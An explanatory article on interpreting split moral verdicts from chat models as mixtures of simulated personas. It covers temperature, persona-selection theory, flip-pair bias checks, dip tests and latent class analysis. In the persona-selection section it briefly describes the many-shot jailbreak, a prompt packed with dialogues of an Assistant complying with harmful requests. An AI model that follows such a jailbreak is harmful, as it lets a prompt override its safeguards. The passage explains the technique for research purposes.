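# Interpreting bimodal moral answers as a mixture of simulated personas

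## What a split in moral answers is, and why simulated characters might explain it

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are computer programs that generate text a small piece at a time. The model picks each piece partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Answers to moral questions sometimes fall into two opposed groups, one approving of an act and the other condemning it, with little in between. One explanation is that the model can imitate many kinds of speaker and imitated different ones on different occasions. Researchers call such a simulated speaker a persona, meaning a character with stable traits, values and style.

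In an invented example, a dying woman asks her nurse whether her son has arrived safely. The nurse knows that he died in a road accident that morning, but tells her that he is fine. A researcher asks a chat model in 200 separate conversations whether the nurse acted rightly, requesting a verdict and a rating from 1 (clearly wrong) to 7 (clearly right). Each conversation, called a run, starts from exactly the same prompt. The model approves of the lie in 120 runs and disapproves in 80, and the ratings cluster around 6 and 2.

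A split is a set of answers that divides like this. The ratings have a bimodal distribution, meaning one with two peaks, or modes. The average rating is about 4.4 (0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 2), a mild approval that hardly any run produced. A user who asked only once would see one firm verdict and no sign of the other.

### How a model produces one answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words; for Claude a token is about 3.5 English characters long, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. Given all the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next:

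P(next token | all tokens so far)

The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This draw, called sampling, is the only step that involves chance. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) point out in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* that whatever else the hardware stores during a conversation is determined by the tokens and the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training. The 200 runs about the nurse therefore all begin in the same state, with the same probabilities for the first token, and diverge when the software draws different tokens.

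A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. In the standard method, a temperature of T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the verdict on the nurse depends on a single token, with a probability of 0.6 for "right" and 0.4 for "wrong" at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, these become 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to 0.69 and 0.31, so 200 runs would produce about 138 approvals. At 0.1, there would be about 197. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so all 200 runs would approve and a researcher would miss the split that appears at temperature 1.

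Measurements show the same tendency. In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) told a 2024 version of GPT-4o to think of a number from 1 to 10, then asked whether it was 7, in 200 fresh trials. The model answered yes in 60.5% of trials at temperature 1 and in 89.5% at temperature 0.1. For the number 6, the same change in temperature reduced yes answers from 20% to 8.5%. Some newer models no longer let users set the temperature. OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many companies' models, warns that Claude 5 Sonnet silently ignores any temperature value, so a researcher could wrongly believe the randomness was off.

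### Base models, post-training and the Assistant

Developers build a chat model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, such as books, news, code and forum threads. The result is a base model, which has no particular role and continues whatever text it receives. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the prompt, Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior job that he has secretly wanted for months. The model continues the story with David writing a lukewarm reference. To predict that continuation well, a model needs some representation of what David wants and what he knows that Linda does not.

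Post-training is the stage that turns the base model into an assistant. Developers format conversations as a script between the user and a character usually named the Assistant, then adjust the model's weights to bring the Assistant's lines closer to what they want. In a common technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank two or more sample texts, and training makes outputs like the higher-ranked ones more likely. The Assistant is the persona that a chat model speaks as by default. Marks and colleagues distinguish this persona from the "AI assistant", which is their term for the whole deployed system.

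Even a base model can play the Assistant. An early method was to put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful Assistant before the user's request and let the base model write the next reply. Post-training makes the model play this role far more reliably. How to interpret a split in moral answers depends on whether post-training also reduces the Assistant to a single character.

### The simulator account

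On the simulator account, a language model is a predictor that generates characters but isn't one itself. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, credit the idea to janus, a pseudonymous writer who set it out in 2022, when the best-known models were still base models. On this account, the network is like the laws of physics, which govern every movement of a chess player's hand, though any opinion about the best opening belongs to the player. Similarly, goals and beliefs belong to the characters in the generated text, and these characters can differ from one text to the next while the network stays the same.

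*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) uses a small experiment to explain why training on prediction would produce anything like characters. Andreas generated 10,000 encyclopedia articles of ten statements each. Each article had a single author, whose type was chosen at random from three equally likely options. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas then trained a small neural network to predict the articles, without labels showing which type of author wrote each one.

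The network's own articles then roughly matched the original proportions: 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% fitted a B-type author, and 36% fitted only an O-type author. A simple classifier could identify the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for A-type articles, 89% of the output was A-type. The network had learned to infer an author from the opening of a text and continue as that author would. It had no beliefs of its own about the little world, since one article could contradict the next.

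Andreas built this data from separate authors, so the experiment shows that a predictor can recover such a structure when it exists, but not that the structure lies behind any given split. There is evidence from real text, but for traits much simpler than a character's moral views. Andreas cites a 2017 study by Radford and colleagues, who trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews. One unit in the network learned to track whether a reviewer was pleased. It agreed with the star ratings 92% of the time, although training had never included them. Forcing the unit high or low made the generated reviews positive or negative. Andreas concedes that real models infer their authors less cleanly than the toy network did, and sometimes contradict themselves within a paragraph.

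Applied to the nurse, the encyclopedia becomes a formula. If several personas can answer, the probability of approval is a sum over them:

P(approve) = w₁ × P(approve | persona 1) + w₂ × P(approve | persona 2) + …

Statisticians call such a sum a mixture. Each weight w is the share of the answers that one persona contributes, and the weights add up to 1. In the simplest version, one persona always approves of the lie and has a weight of 0.6, while the other never approves and has a weight of 0.4. Over 200 runs, that gives 120 approvals. But different weights can produce the same counts. If each persona answers in 100 runs, the first always approves, and the second approves one time in five, the total is also 100 + 20 = 120. A single author who holds both views could also produce both verdicts, which is the main alternative to the persona explanation.

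Sampling can select a persona partway through a text. Andreas gives the example of the unfinished sentence "The best evidence that rutabagas are", which doesn't suggest an eccentric writer. If sampling happens to add "sentient", the most plausible continuation becomes whatever a believer in sentient root vegetables would write. In the nurse example, a run that opens with a remark about honesty at the end of life makes a strict speaker more probable, and therefore a verdict of "wrong" as well. If the researcher requires the verdict as the first word, no earlier sampled text could have selected a speaker. The draw of that one token decides the verdict, and the explanation that follows comes from whichever speaker fits it.

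### Role-play and the game of twenty questions

Shanahan and colleagues describe the same idea as role-play. A chat system begins the conversation with a hidden script that describes a helpful character, perhaps with sample dialogue, and the model continues playing that character. But they find the comparison with an actor flawed, because an actor studies one role in advance, whereas a language model generates a distribution of characters and narrows it as the conversation proceeds, more like a performer in improvised theatre. They call this a "superposition" of characters, a term from quantum physics that here means only a probability distribution over all the characters who fit the text so far.

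They illustrate it with the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. A person picks an object, say a teapot, and answers every question about it. A chat model told to "think of an object" doesn't pick one. It gives a yes or no consistent with its earlier answers, and each answer rules out some objects. When the guesser gives up, the model names an object that fits. If the guesser regenerates that last reply, the model often names a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. That could not happen if the model had chosen the object at the start.

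Later work has confirmed this lack of commitment and proved part of it mathematically. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, consider a model that sees only the public conversation. Suppose that two secret words both fit the game so far, but the next guess calls for a different reply depending on which word is the secret. The model has only the conversation to go on, so its reply probabilities are the same in both cases and cannot be right for both. In tests, the researchers stopped games of Hangman after four turns, copied the conversation, asked for the word in one copy, and asked about candidate words in the others. Four open models working from the public conversation alone gave answers consistent with a single word in only 2% to 12% of games. When the models could keep their private reasoning from turn to turn, the figure rose to between 82% and 98%. Shanahan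 and colleagues had foreseen that a model can commit itself if it writes the object down where the user can't see it.

Their assumption that each answer will agree with all the earlier ones has held up less well than the rest of their description, because real models often contradict themselves. Huang and colleagues ran a yes-or-no game of up to 250 questions about the size, weight and hardness of a secret object. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in all 200 trials and GPT-4o in 173 of them. Those models are old now, but the problem persists. In November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games in which ChatGPT's voice mode claimed to have chosen a five-digit number and scored their guesses. In every game, its scores contradicted each other by the seventh turn. In one game, the first six scores left a single possible number, 73685, but when they guessed it, the system scored only two digits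 as correct. A simulated character may be no more stable than a simulated secret, so the stability that the word "persona" implies needs to be checked within each run.

The analogy between a secret object and a moral character is also limited. A secret has to be chosen afresh in each conversation, and the weights cannot hold it because they are the same for every user and do not change during a chat. But training could have written a moral disposition such as "merciful lies are acceptable" into the weights, where it would affect every run alike. Twenty questions shows that a model can give a definite answer without having chosen it beforehand, but not that its moral answers are equally unsettled before sampling starts. Shanahan and colleagues say that they are describing the base model, before any reinforcement learning. The nurse example concerns a chat model, so explaining it requires an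 account of what post-training does to the range of characters.

### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues, writing at Anthropic, offer such an account, which they call the persona selection model. Their formal statement has four steps.

1. Pre-training teaches the model a distribution over personas. This distribution contains many hypotheses about what the Assistant is like, for instance that it is helpful, rude or manipulative.
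2. Post-training updates the distribution, with each training episode as a piece of evidence. An episode consists of an input x and a response y. Hypotheses on which the Assistant would respond to x with y gain probability, and hypotheses on which it would do the opposite lose it.
3. The result is still a distribution over Assistant personas. Chance, and whatever information the conversation supplies, therefore still affect which Assistant appears in a given run.
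4. The behaviour of the Assistant persona is a key determinant of how the AI assistant behaves. To predict the system, one should ask what the Assistant would do.

The second step has the form of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

P(persona | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, persona) × P(persona)

In an invented example, two hypotheses start out equally probable, one that the Assistant is gentle and accepts merciful lies, and the other that it is strict and rejects all lies. In a training episode, the Assistant refuses to write a false job reference. If the strict Assistant would refuse with a probability of 0.9 and the gentle one with 0.5, the probability of the strict hypothesis rises from 50% to 64%. Five independent episodes of this kind would raise it from 50% to 95%. An episode about a spreadsheet formula, which both would handle in the same way,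 doesn't change the probabilities. On this model, a split can survive a lot of post-training if the characters who disagree about the case would respond differently in only a few of the episodes. The update describes the effect of training; the developers' software adjusts weights and never computes these probabilities.

The third step matters most for the 200 runs. Marks and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the Assistant is a single, coherent persona across contexts. To show how strongly context can shape the Assistant, they use the many-shot jailbreak, a prompt packed with sample dialogues in which an Assistant complies with harmful requests. They interpret the samples as overwhelming evidence that this particular Assistant complies with everything, and the model continues accordingly. In the nurse example, the prompt is the same in every run, so context cannot explain the difference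 between the approving and disapproving runs. If different Assistants appeared, the random sampling of tokens in each run selected them.

The paper describes other limits to the model. Post-training can teach abilities that no persona from pre-training had, such as the format for calling a software tool. Some inputs make a chat model drop the Assistant and continue the text like a base model. The simulation can also be poor, producing odd behaviour that belongs to no character. The paper leaves open how complete its account is and whether anything besides the personas has goals. Any of the 200 answers could in principle come from a poor simulation or a lapse into base-model behaviour, though these failures would be more likely to scatter the ratings than to gather them at 2 and 6.

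The persona selection model thus allows for a split without requiring one. It is compatible with a gentle Assistant in some runs and a strict one in the rest, or with a single Assistant who finds the nurse's case hard and comes down on either side. Both would produce the same counts, so the counts can't show whether the 120 and the 80 come from different characters. The ratings can't show this either if the single Assistant argues firmly for whichever side it has taken.

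## Checking that the split is not produced by the wording or the pooling

The 120 approvals and 80 disapprovals of the nurse may have nothing to do with characters, or even with the nurse. A model that tends to answer "yes", or to pick the option printed last, can give opposite verdicts when the wording of the question changes. Answers to several different questions can also look like a split once a researcher puts them together. The first checks rule out these causes, in this order:

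1. Choose one dilemma and keep its text fixed.
2. Start a fresh run for every answer, with the same model version and settings.
3. Vary the wording of the question, the order of the options and the labels for the answers independently of one another, and record which version each run received.
4. Count refusals and unreadable answers.
5. Only then look for two groups, starting within each version of the question.

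### One dilemma in fresh runs

Suppose a researcher asks a model about ten dilemmas, 20 times each. The model always rates five of the acts near 6 and the other five near 2. The 200 pooled ratings form two peaks, although the model never changed its answer to any question.

Pooling could also create an apparent split in the data from *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) asked 12 models whether a scarce treatment should go to Patient A, to Patient B, whose habits had harmed their health, or to one of the two at random. With its reasoning mode off, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose Patient A in 85% of the hip replacement trials and the random option in every kidney and lung trial. If a researcher pooled equal numbers of trials from the three settings, Patient A would get 28% of the answers, which would look like a minority view that the model sometimes expresses. Even the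 hip trials combine several versions of the story, which differ in what Patient B, a smoker, knew about the risks.

Repeated answers to one fixed prompt are usually fairly uniform. Hosseini and colleagues ran each condition ten times at temperature 1 and measured how often a model gave its most common rating. The median across 19 model configurations was between 63% and 84%, depending on the question. Choosing at random would give 20% on their five-point scale and 14% on their seven-point scale. A near-even split on a single prompt would therefore be unusual, but this measure alone can't detect one. A model that gives a 6 in 63% of runs gets the same figure whether its other ratings are all 5s or all 2s. Ten runs are also too few to detect a split reliably, because a model that approves of the nurse 60% of the time would still give at least eight matching verdicts out of ten in about 18%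 of such tests.

Each answer needs its own run because earlier answers stay in the conversation and influence later ones. In the main healthcare experiment, a model went through many stories in one session. When the researchers asked each question separately, average ratings changed by 0.44 points on the five-point scale and 0.56 on the seven-point scale. Their main conclusions held, but a shift of that size could blur or exaggerate a split.

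### Flip pairs

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, gave 28 models 680 ambiguous moral scenarios and 687 clear ones. They wrote each question in six forms, using three templates and two orders of the options, and averaged each model's choices over all six. They also measured how much a model's choices changed between forms separately from how uncertain it was within one form. Some models that looked undecided overall were in fact sensitive to the wording.

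A more recent method makes the comparison exact. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, uses flip pairs, which are two versions of a question that pose the same decision and differ in one feature. (This is a different Huang from the author of the number-guessing trials.) For the nurse, one version could be "Do you approve of the lie?" and the other "Do you oppose the lie?" Answering yes to the first endorses the lie, and so does answering no to the second. Let p₊ be the share of runs that endorse the lie when "yes" is the endorsing answer, and p₋ the share when "no" is. Then:

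stance: z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

bias: b = p₊ − p₋

Both run from −1 to 1. In the stance, the effect of the word cancels out; in the bias, the model's view of the lie cancels out. Three invented models show how this works:

| | Yes to "approve?" | Yes to "oppose?" | p₊ | p₋ | Stance | Bias | Endorsement when pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 90% | 90% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 | 50% |
| Model 2 | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
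| Model 3 | 60% | 40% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 60% |

Models 1 and 2 look identical in the pooled data, where each endorses the lie in half of its runs. But Model 1 mostly answers yes to either version of the question, so its split disappears when the researcher separates the two versions. Of the two models, only Model 2 gives both verdicts equally often under each wording, which makes it a candidate for a mixture of characters. To pass this check, the 120 and 80 should look like Model 3's results.

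The measures that Scherrer and colleagues used also distinguish the first two models. These measures express uncertainty as entropy, which for two options runs from 0 bits, when the model always chooses the same one, to 1 bit, when it chooses each half the time. Both models have an entropy of 1 bit in the pooled data, but within a single wording Model 1's entropy is 0.47 bits, while Model 2's is still 1 bit.

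### Word, position and the affirmative verdict

Huang applied flip pairs to twenty dilemmas, most drawn from historical events. The dilemmas were about sacrificing some people to save others, failing to act, redistributing money and assisting a suicide. Huang tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 configurations, which differed mainly in how much reasoning they allowed. Each of the 1.35 million trials was a fresh request at temperature 1.

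In an ordinary yes/no question, three things change together: the verdict, the word that expresses it and the place where that word is printed. Huang separated them by crossing the features, which means testing every combination. The first design combined "approve" or "oppose" with "yes" or "no" printed first. This gives one bias for each printing order, and the two biases yield separate effects for word and position:

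word effect = ½ (bias with "yes" first + bias with "no" first)

position effect = ½ (bias with "yes" first − bias with "no" first)

Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off had the largest total bias, −0.91 when "yes" was printed first. Of this, −0.70 came from favouring the word "no" and −0.21 from favouring the option printed last. Both effects favoured "no" in this order, so the model usually said no whether the question was about approving or opposing. When "no" was printed first, the effects partly cancelled, leaving a bias of about −0.5. These figures are based on incomplete data, since only 43% of the planned sets of four matching versions had four readable answers.

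The tendency to answer "no" to both questions depended largely on the printed word. It shrank when arbitrary labels replaced "yes" and "no" while the questions stayed the same, which should not happen if the answers reflected a neutral view of the dilemma. Huang accepts that yes/no data can't fully exclude neutrality, since someone who neither approves nor opposes could reasonably say no to both.

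The second design used such labels. A question might end with an instruction to answer "A" for yes or "B" for no. Huang independently swapped the verb, the meaning of the letters and the printing order, making eight versions. Huang uses the term "verdict attachment" for any remaining preference for affirming the question, whichever verb it contains. For Sonnet 4.5, it was +0.04, indistinguishable from zero.

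GPT-5.6-Luna, a newer model, showed the opposite pattern. With reasoning off, its total yes/no bias was only −0.08 and its word effect −0.03, so it would have passed an ordinary flip test. But its verdict attachment was +0.42, the largest in the study, which corresponds to endorsement rates of 0.71 and 0.29 in a flip pair with a stance of zero. The attachment also appeared with numbers, symbols and other labels and at every reasoning setting, ranging from +0.16 to +0.42.

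However, the size of this effect depends on how the researcher reverses the question. In a follow-up, Huang replaced the whole question instead of one verb. For the nurse, this would mean asking whether she should say that the son is fine, and then whether she should tell the truth. Luna's verdict attachment fell to between +0.07 and +0.13, too small to distinguish from zero, while its total yes/no bias grew from −0.08 to −0.35. A researcher who finds that a split persists when "oppose" replaces "approve" should therefore try at least one other kind of reversal.

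These biases matter most for exactly the dilemmas that are likely to produce splits. Huang models the endorsement rates in a flip pair as

p₊ = σ((θ + m)/s) and p₋ = σ((θ − m)/s),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. Here θ is the model's stance as measured by ratings, m is the shift caused by the wording, and s is how gradually the model moves from rejecting to endorsing as its stance rises. Take m = 0.2 and s = 0.2. On a dilemma with a stance of 0, the endorsement rates are 0.73 and 0.27, a bias of 0.46. On one with a stance of 0.8, they are 0.99 and 0.95, and the bias is only 0.04. So a researcher who tests the wording on an easy question, and finds no effect, has learned little about the nurse.

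Reasoning changes the biases too. Giving Sonnet 4.5 a reasoning budget of 8,000 tokens moved its total bias 0.70 closer to zero. Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.22 at high reasoning effort, though its total bias barely changed. Runs with different reasoning settings therefore shouldn't be pooled.

### Ratings and free text

Ratings depend less than yes/no answers on the form of the question. Huang had each model rate both possible courses of action under 24 conditions, which varied the scale, its direction, the wording and the course in question. The stance θ is the average acceptability of one course minus that of the other. Equivalent versions typically differed by 0.10 to 0.21 on the scale from −1 to 1, whereas yes/no biases reached 0.91. In the median configuration, 90% of the variation between versions came from the versions themselves and 10% from chance differences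 between repeats. In 40% of cases, repeating a prompt gave the same rating every time. It is therefore better to run several wordings a few times each than to run one wording another hundred times.

The last check removes the answer options. In Huang's free-text trials, the model stated its decision in its own words, and a second model classified the decision or recorded that there was none. Two classifiers from different companies both found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 responses and never assigned opposite decisions to the same response. Across dilemmas, the median correlation between the free-text stances and the ratings was 0.87. The free-text stances correlated equally well with the yes/no stances after correction for bias.

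This agreement is about average stances, so it doesn't show that a split on one dilemma would reappear in free text. To test that for the nurse dilemma, the researcher would need to collect another 200 free-text verdicts. If about 120 approve and 80 disapprove, the answer format did not create the split.

A model answering in free text can also avoid choosing, which a question with two options doesn't allow. In the healthcare study, "decide randomly" received 79% of the answers across five models. When the researchers renamed this option "decline to choose", it still received 59%. Without a third option, the models would have had to name a patient or refuse, and the result could have looked like a disagreement about who deserved the treatment.

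### Refusals and unreadable answers

If 60 runs approve of the nurse, 40 disapprove and 100 refuse to answer, a report of "60% approval" leaves out half the results. Refusals tend to concentrate on particular questions and settings. They made up 4.3% of Huang's trials, nearly all on two dilemmas about a vet. Huang left both dilemmas out of the main results. Sonnet 4.5 refused to answer them every time, while Luna never refused. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused nearly all of the 480 requests to rate them with reasoning off, but none with a reasoning budget of 8,000 tokens.

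Some apparent refusals are substantive answers. Huang's software flagged 121 responses from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as refusals, but in 118 of them the model discussed the question and declined to put a moral judgement on a numerical scale.

Unreadable answers can bias the counts in the same way. Huang's strictest software could read only 65% of the yes/no answers that Sonnet 4.6 gave at maximum reasoning. Nearly all the others contained a plain "yes" or "no" surrounded by formatting marks. The readable share varied from 44% to 78% between versions of the question and was higher for dilemmas where the model leaned more strongly toward one answer. Dropping the unreadable answers would therefore have removed disproportionately many answers from the dilemmas where the model was closest to undecided.

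### Testing for two peaks

A graded scale can show whether answers fall in the middle or cluster on either side of it. The nurse ratings are bimodal because they cluster around 2 and 6, with few at 4. A model that mildly approved, with some random variation, would produce a single peak around 4 or 5. A yes/no question can't distinguish these cases, because a 60% approval rate could come from firm verdicts on both sides or from slight leanings.

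The standard check is the dip test, which J. A. Hartigan and P. M. Hartigan published in 1985. Di Martino, Cinelli and Cerqueti (2025) describe how it works in *Z-Dip*. The software calculates the share of ratings at or below each point on the scale, which gives a cumulative curve. It then finds the single-peaked distribution whose cumulative curve is closest to that of the ratings. The largest gap between the two curves is the dip. The software compares this dip with those of random samples of the same size from a uniform distribution, which is flat and therefore the least peaked of all single-peaked distributions. If such samples rarely have a dip as large, the researcher rejects a single peak.

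If every approving run rated the nurse exactly 6 and every disapproving run exactly 2, the dip would be 0.2, half the share of the smaller group. Coding the verdicts as 1 for yes and 0 for no also gives 0.2, so for a yes/no item the dip only restates the proportions. *Package {diptest}* (Maechler and Ringach, 2025), the manual for a widely used version of the test, includes a sample of just four values, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The sample is labeled "perfect bi-modal" and has a p-value of zero, meaning that a uniform sample would essentially never have such a dip.

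Whole-number ratings cause a related problem, because the test assumes that values can fall anywhere on the scale. Suppose 50 runs give a 3, 100 give a 4 and 50 give a 5. The ratings have one obvious peak, but their dip is 0.125, far more than 200 draws from a uniform distribution normally produce. A researcher can reduce the problem by using a scale from 0 to 100, or can compare the dip with samples from a single-peaked distribution on the same seven numbers. *Comparing Likert and visual analogue scales in ecological momentary assessment*, a study of people's repeated self-ratings, added a little random noise before counting peaks. It reports that less noise made its method more likely to find several peaks, so a researcher should fix the amount in advance.

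A second approach is to fit the ratings with one bell curve and then with two, and check whether two curves improve the fit enough to justify the extra complexity. This comparison can mislead when the data are skewed. *Handicap principle implies emergence of dimorphic mating displays* (2015), a study of animal ornaments, notes that two curves will generally fit a single skewed group better than one curve will. Moral ratings are often skewed, for instance when most runs give a 7 and the rest trail off towards 4.

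The bimodality coefficient has the same weakness. In large samples, it is (skewness² + 1) / kurtosis, where skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is and kurtosis measures how heavy its tails are. Values above 5/9 suggest two peaks, but a yes/no item always scores 1, the maximum, even if 99% of the answers agree. In *Good things peak in pairs*, Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues (2013) constructed a skewed distribution with one peak that scored higher than a similar one with two. They recommend using the coefficient together with the dip test and inspecting the histogram if the two disagree.

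With a very large number of runs, the dip test can reject a single peak because of trivial irregularities. Di Martino and colleagues therefore take the observed dip, subtract the average dip of uniform samples of the same size, and divide by the standard deviation of those samples' dips. This makes results from different sample sizes easier to compare. For extremely large datasets, they also recommend testing smaller subsamples.

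Conversely, a real mixture can have a single peak if its components are close together. In simulations for *Analyzing the fine structure of distributions*, the dip test reliably detected two equal-sized bell-shaped groups only when their averages were about 2.4 standard deviations apart, even with 31,000 values. If a gentle character rated the nurse around 5, a strict one rated her around 3, and each had a standard deviation of 1, their ratings would form a single hump around 4.

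## Telling a mixture of characters from one undecided respondent

Suppose the split over the nurse passes all these checks, and the model still approves in about 120 of 200 fresh runs when the researcher reverses the question or removes the answer options. The researcher can then test whether different characters gave the two verdicts by asking several questions in the same run, because a character should carry its views from one question to the next. Repeating a single question can't show this, however often the researcher asks it.

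### The hypothesis and its rivals

On the persona hypothesis, the answers to one question form a mixture, to which each persona contributes according to its weight. For several questions in one run, the hypothesis makes a stronger claim, because the same persona answers all of them:

P(answer 1, answer 2, …) = Σₖ wₖ × P(answer 1 | persona k) × P(answer 2 | persona k) × …

Here wₖ is the weight of persona k, and the sum runs over all the personas.

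Wang, Wu and Zeevi (2026) use this equation in *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* to predict how people will answer surveys. They treat each person as one of a fixed list of personas and estimate each persona's answers by giving its description to a language model. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that once the persona is known, one answer gives no further information about the next. They call this a simplifying assumption.

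Three other explanations could produce the same 120 and 80:

1. **One undecided respondent.** The same Assistant speaks in every run and approves of the lie with a fixed probability of 0.6, as if tossing a weighted coin.
2. **A report of how people divide.** About 60% of the people whose writing the model learned from would approve of the lie, and the model reproduces that proportion.
3. **An early chance word.** The model reasons before giving its verdict. An opening that happens to mention comfort leads to approval, and one that happens to mention honesty leads to disapproval.

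The second explanation has two versions. If the model matches the human proportion separately for each question, its answers look like those of the undecided respondent. If it imitates one member of the public per run, it is a mixture of characters with weights taken from the population. A researcher could test whether the proportions come from people by comparing the model's approval rates on many dilemmas with survey results on the same dilemmas.

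In both the third explanation and the persona hypothesis, sampled words decide the verdict. If those words only start an argument about the nurse, as in the third explanation, they should have no influence on cases where that argument doesn't apply. Under the persona hypothesis they should influence those cases too, because they determine who is speaking and therefore what the speaker thinks about them.

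### Why one question is not enough

A single yes/no question gives the researcher one number, the share of approvals. Even a mixture of only two personas has three unknowns, namely one weight and two approval probabilities. Suppose a gentle persona has a weight of 0.6 and approves with a probability of 0.95, while a strict one has a weight of 0.4 and approves with a probability of 0.05. The overall approval rate is

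0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59

The same 59% approval rate could come from one undecided respondent or from two milder personas, with the same weights, who approve with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.35.

More runs make the 59% more precise but don't show whether it comes from a mixture of characters or one undecided respondent. A mixture would select a persona afresh for each run, so on either hypothesis each run independently has a 59% chance of ending in approval. The number of approvals in 200 runs therefore has a standard deviation of about 7 in both cases. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) point out in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* that sequences of draws can reveal how the underlying probability varies, but single draws of a 0 or a 1 can't.

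### Two questions in one run

The researcher therefore adds a second dilemma to each run. A bus driver lets a passenger who has lost his wallet ride for free, against company rules. Suppose the gentle persona again approves with a probability of 0.95 and the strict one with 0.05. Each question on its own still gets 59% approval, but the combinations differ sharply from those of an undecided respondent who decides each case independently:

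| Verdicts in the run | Two characters | One undecided respondent |
|---|---|---|
| Approves of both | 54% | 35% |
| Approves of the nurse only | 5% | 24% |
| Approves of the driver only | 5% | 24% |
| Approves of neither | 36% | 17% |

The 54% comes from the mixture equation: 0.6 × 0.95² + 0.4 × 0.05² = 0.5425. For the undecided respondent, the figure is 0.59² = 0.348. The gap between the two is the covariance of the answers, and for two personas it has a simple form:

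covariance = w₁ × w₂ × (gap between the personas on question 1) × (gap on question 2)

In the example, this is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.194. Dividing by the variance of a single answer, 0.59 × 0.41 = 0.242, gives a correlation of about 0.80.

A low correlation on a single pair of questions is weak evidence against a mixture. If the two personas agree about the bus driver, the second gap is zero and so is the correlation. The milder personas, who differ by only 0.4 on each question, produce a correlation of 0.16, and a researcher would need about 310 runs for an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level.

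Answers to the second question should also be split when the researcher asks it alone, because a question with 99% approval has almost no variation to correlate with the first. *QSTN* (2025), which presents a software framework for giving questionnaires to language models, distinguishes between asking each question in a new context, asking the questions one after another in the same conversation, and putting them all in one prompt. The first method gives each question's approval rate without influence from the others. The second and third allow the researcher to measure correlations.

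### Why two personas need at least three questions

A high correlation shows that something varies from run to run and affects both answers, but it isn't enough to determine the personas' weights or views. Two yes/no questions have four possible combinations of answers, whose shares must add up to 1, so they give the researcher three independent numbers. That is too few to determine a mixture of two personas, which has five unknowns: one weight and four approval probabilities.

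Many different mixtures therefore fit the data equally well. The table above fits a gentle persona with a weight of 0.60 and approval probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, but also a weight of 0.55 with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.10, or a weight of 0.64 with probabilities of 0.92 and almost zero. The range is much wider when the correlation is weak: for the milder personas, any weight between 0.2 and 0.9 can reproduce the results exactly.

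Each further question adds two unknowns but doubles the number of answer combinations:

| Yes/no questions | Independent proportions | Unknowns for two personas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 |

Three questions are the minimum. The third one settles the weight because it adds a three-way pattern to the three pairwise covariances c₁₂, c₁₃ and c₂₃. Code approval as 1 and disapproval as 0, subtract each question's average, multiply the three results in each run, and call the average product t. For two personas,

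(1 − 2w)² / (w(1 − w)) = t² / (c₁₂ × c₁₃ × c₂₃)

If a third question follows the same pattern as the nurse and the driver, each covariance is 0.194 and t is −0.035. The right-hand side is then 0.167, which gives a weight of 0.6 or 0.4. Because t is negative, the more approving persona has the larger weight. The formula works only if all three questions divide the personas. If one doesn't, two of the covariances are zero.

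With three questions, there are as many unknowns as proportions, so the two-persona model will often fit perfectly whether or not it is true. With four questions, there are six more proportions than unknowns, which makes a bad fit possible and the test more informative.

Statisticians call this kind of model latent class analysis. *Latent Class Analysis of Digital Content Use Contexts in AI-Generated Synthetic Personas* (2026) applies it to five yes/no features of artificial user profiles, mainly comparing models with one to four classes. The criteria for comparing them include measures of fit that penalise extra classes, the size of the smallest class, how certain the class assignments are, and whether repeated runs reach the same best solution. In the nurse study, the one-class model represents the undecided respondent, so comparing it with models that have more classes tests the persona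 hypothesis against its simplest alternative.

A correlation could also come from one character whose leniency varies smoothly from run to run. Asking more questions helps to distinguish this from a mixture of two characters. Suppose each run contains ten dilemmas of the same kind. With the gentle and strict personas, only about 1% of runs would have between three and seven approvals, compared with 83% for an undecided respondent. A single character with smoothly varying leniency would typically spread the counts more widely than the undecided respondent, but without as deep a gap in the middle as the two personas would leave.

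### Sampled words have to select the character

Only sampled words can select a persona, as with the secret object in twenty questions, because the computation before the first sampled word is the same in every run. A weight of 0.6 in the mixture equation means that 60% of the sampled texts continue as the gentle persona would, not that the model picks that persona at the start of 60% of runs. Any link between the nurse and driver verdicts within a run must therefore pass through the text.

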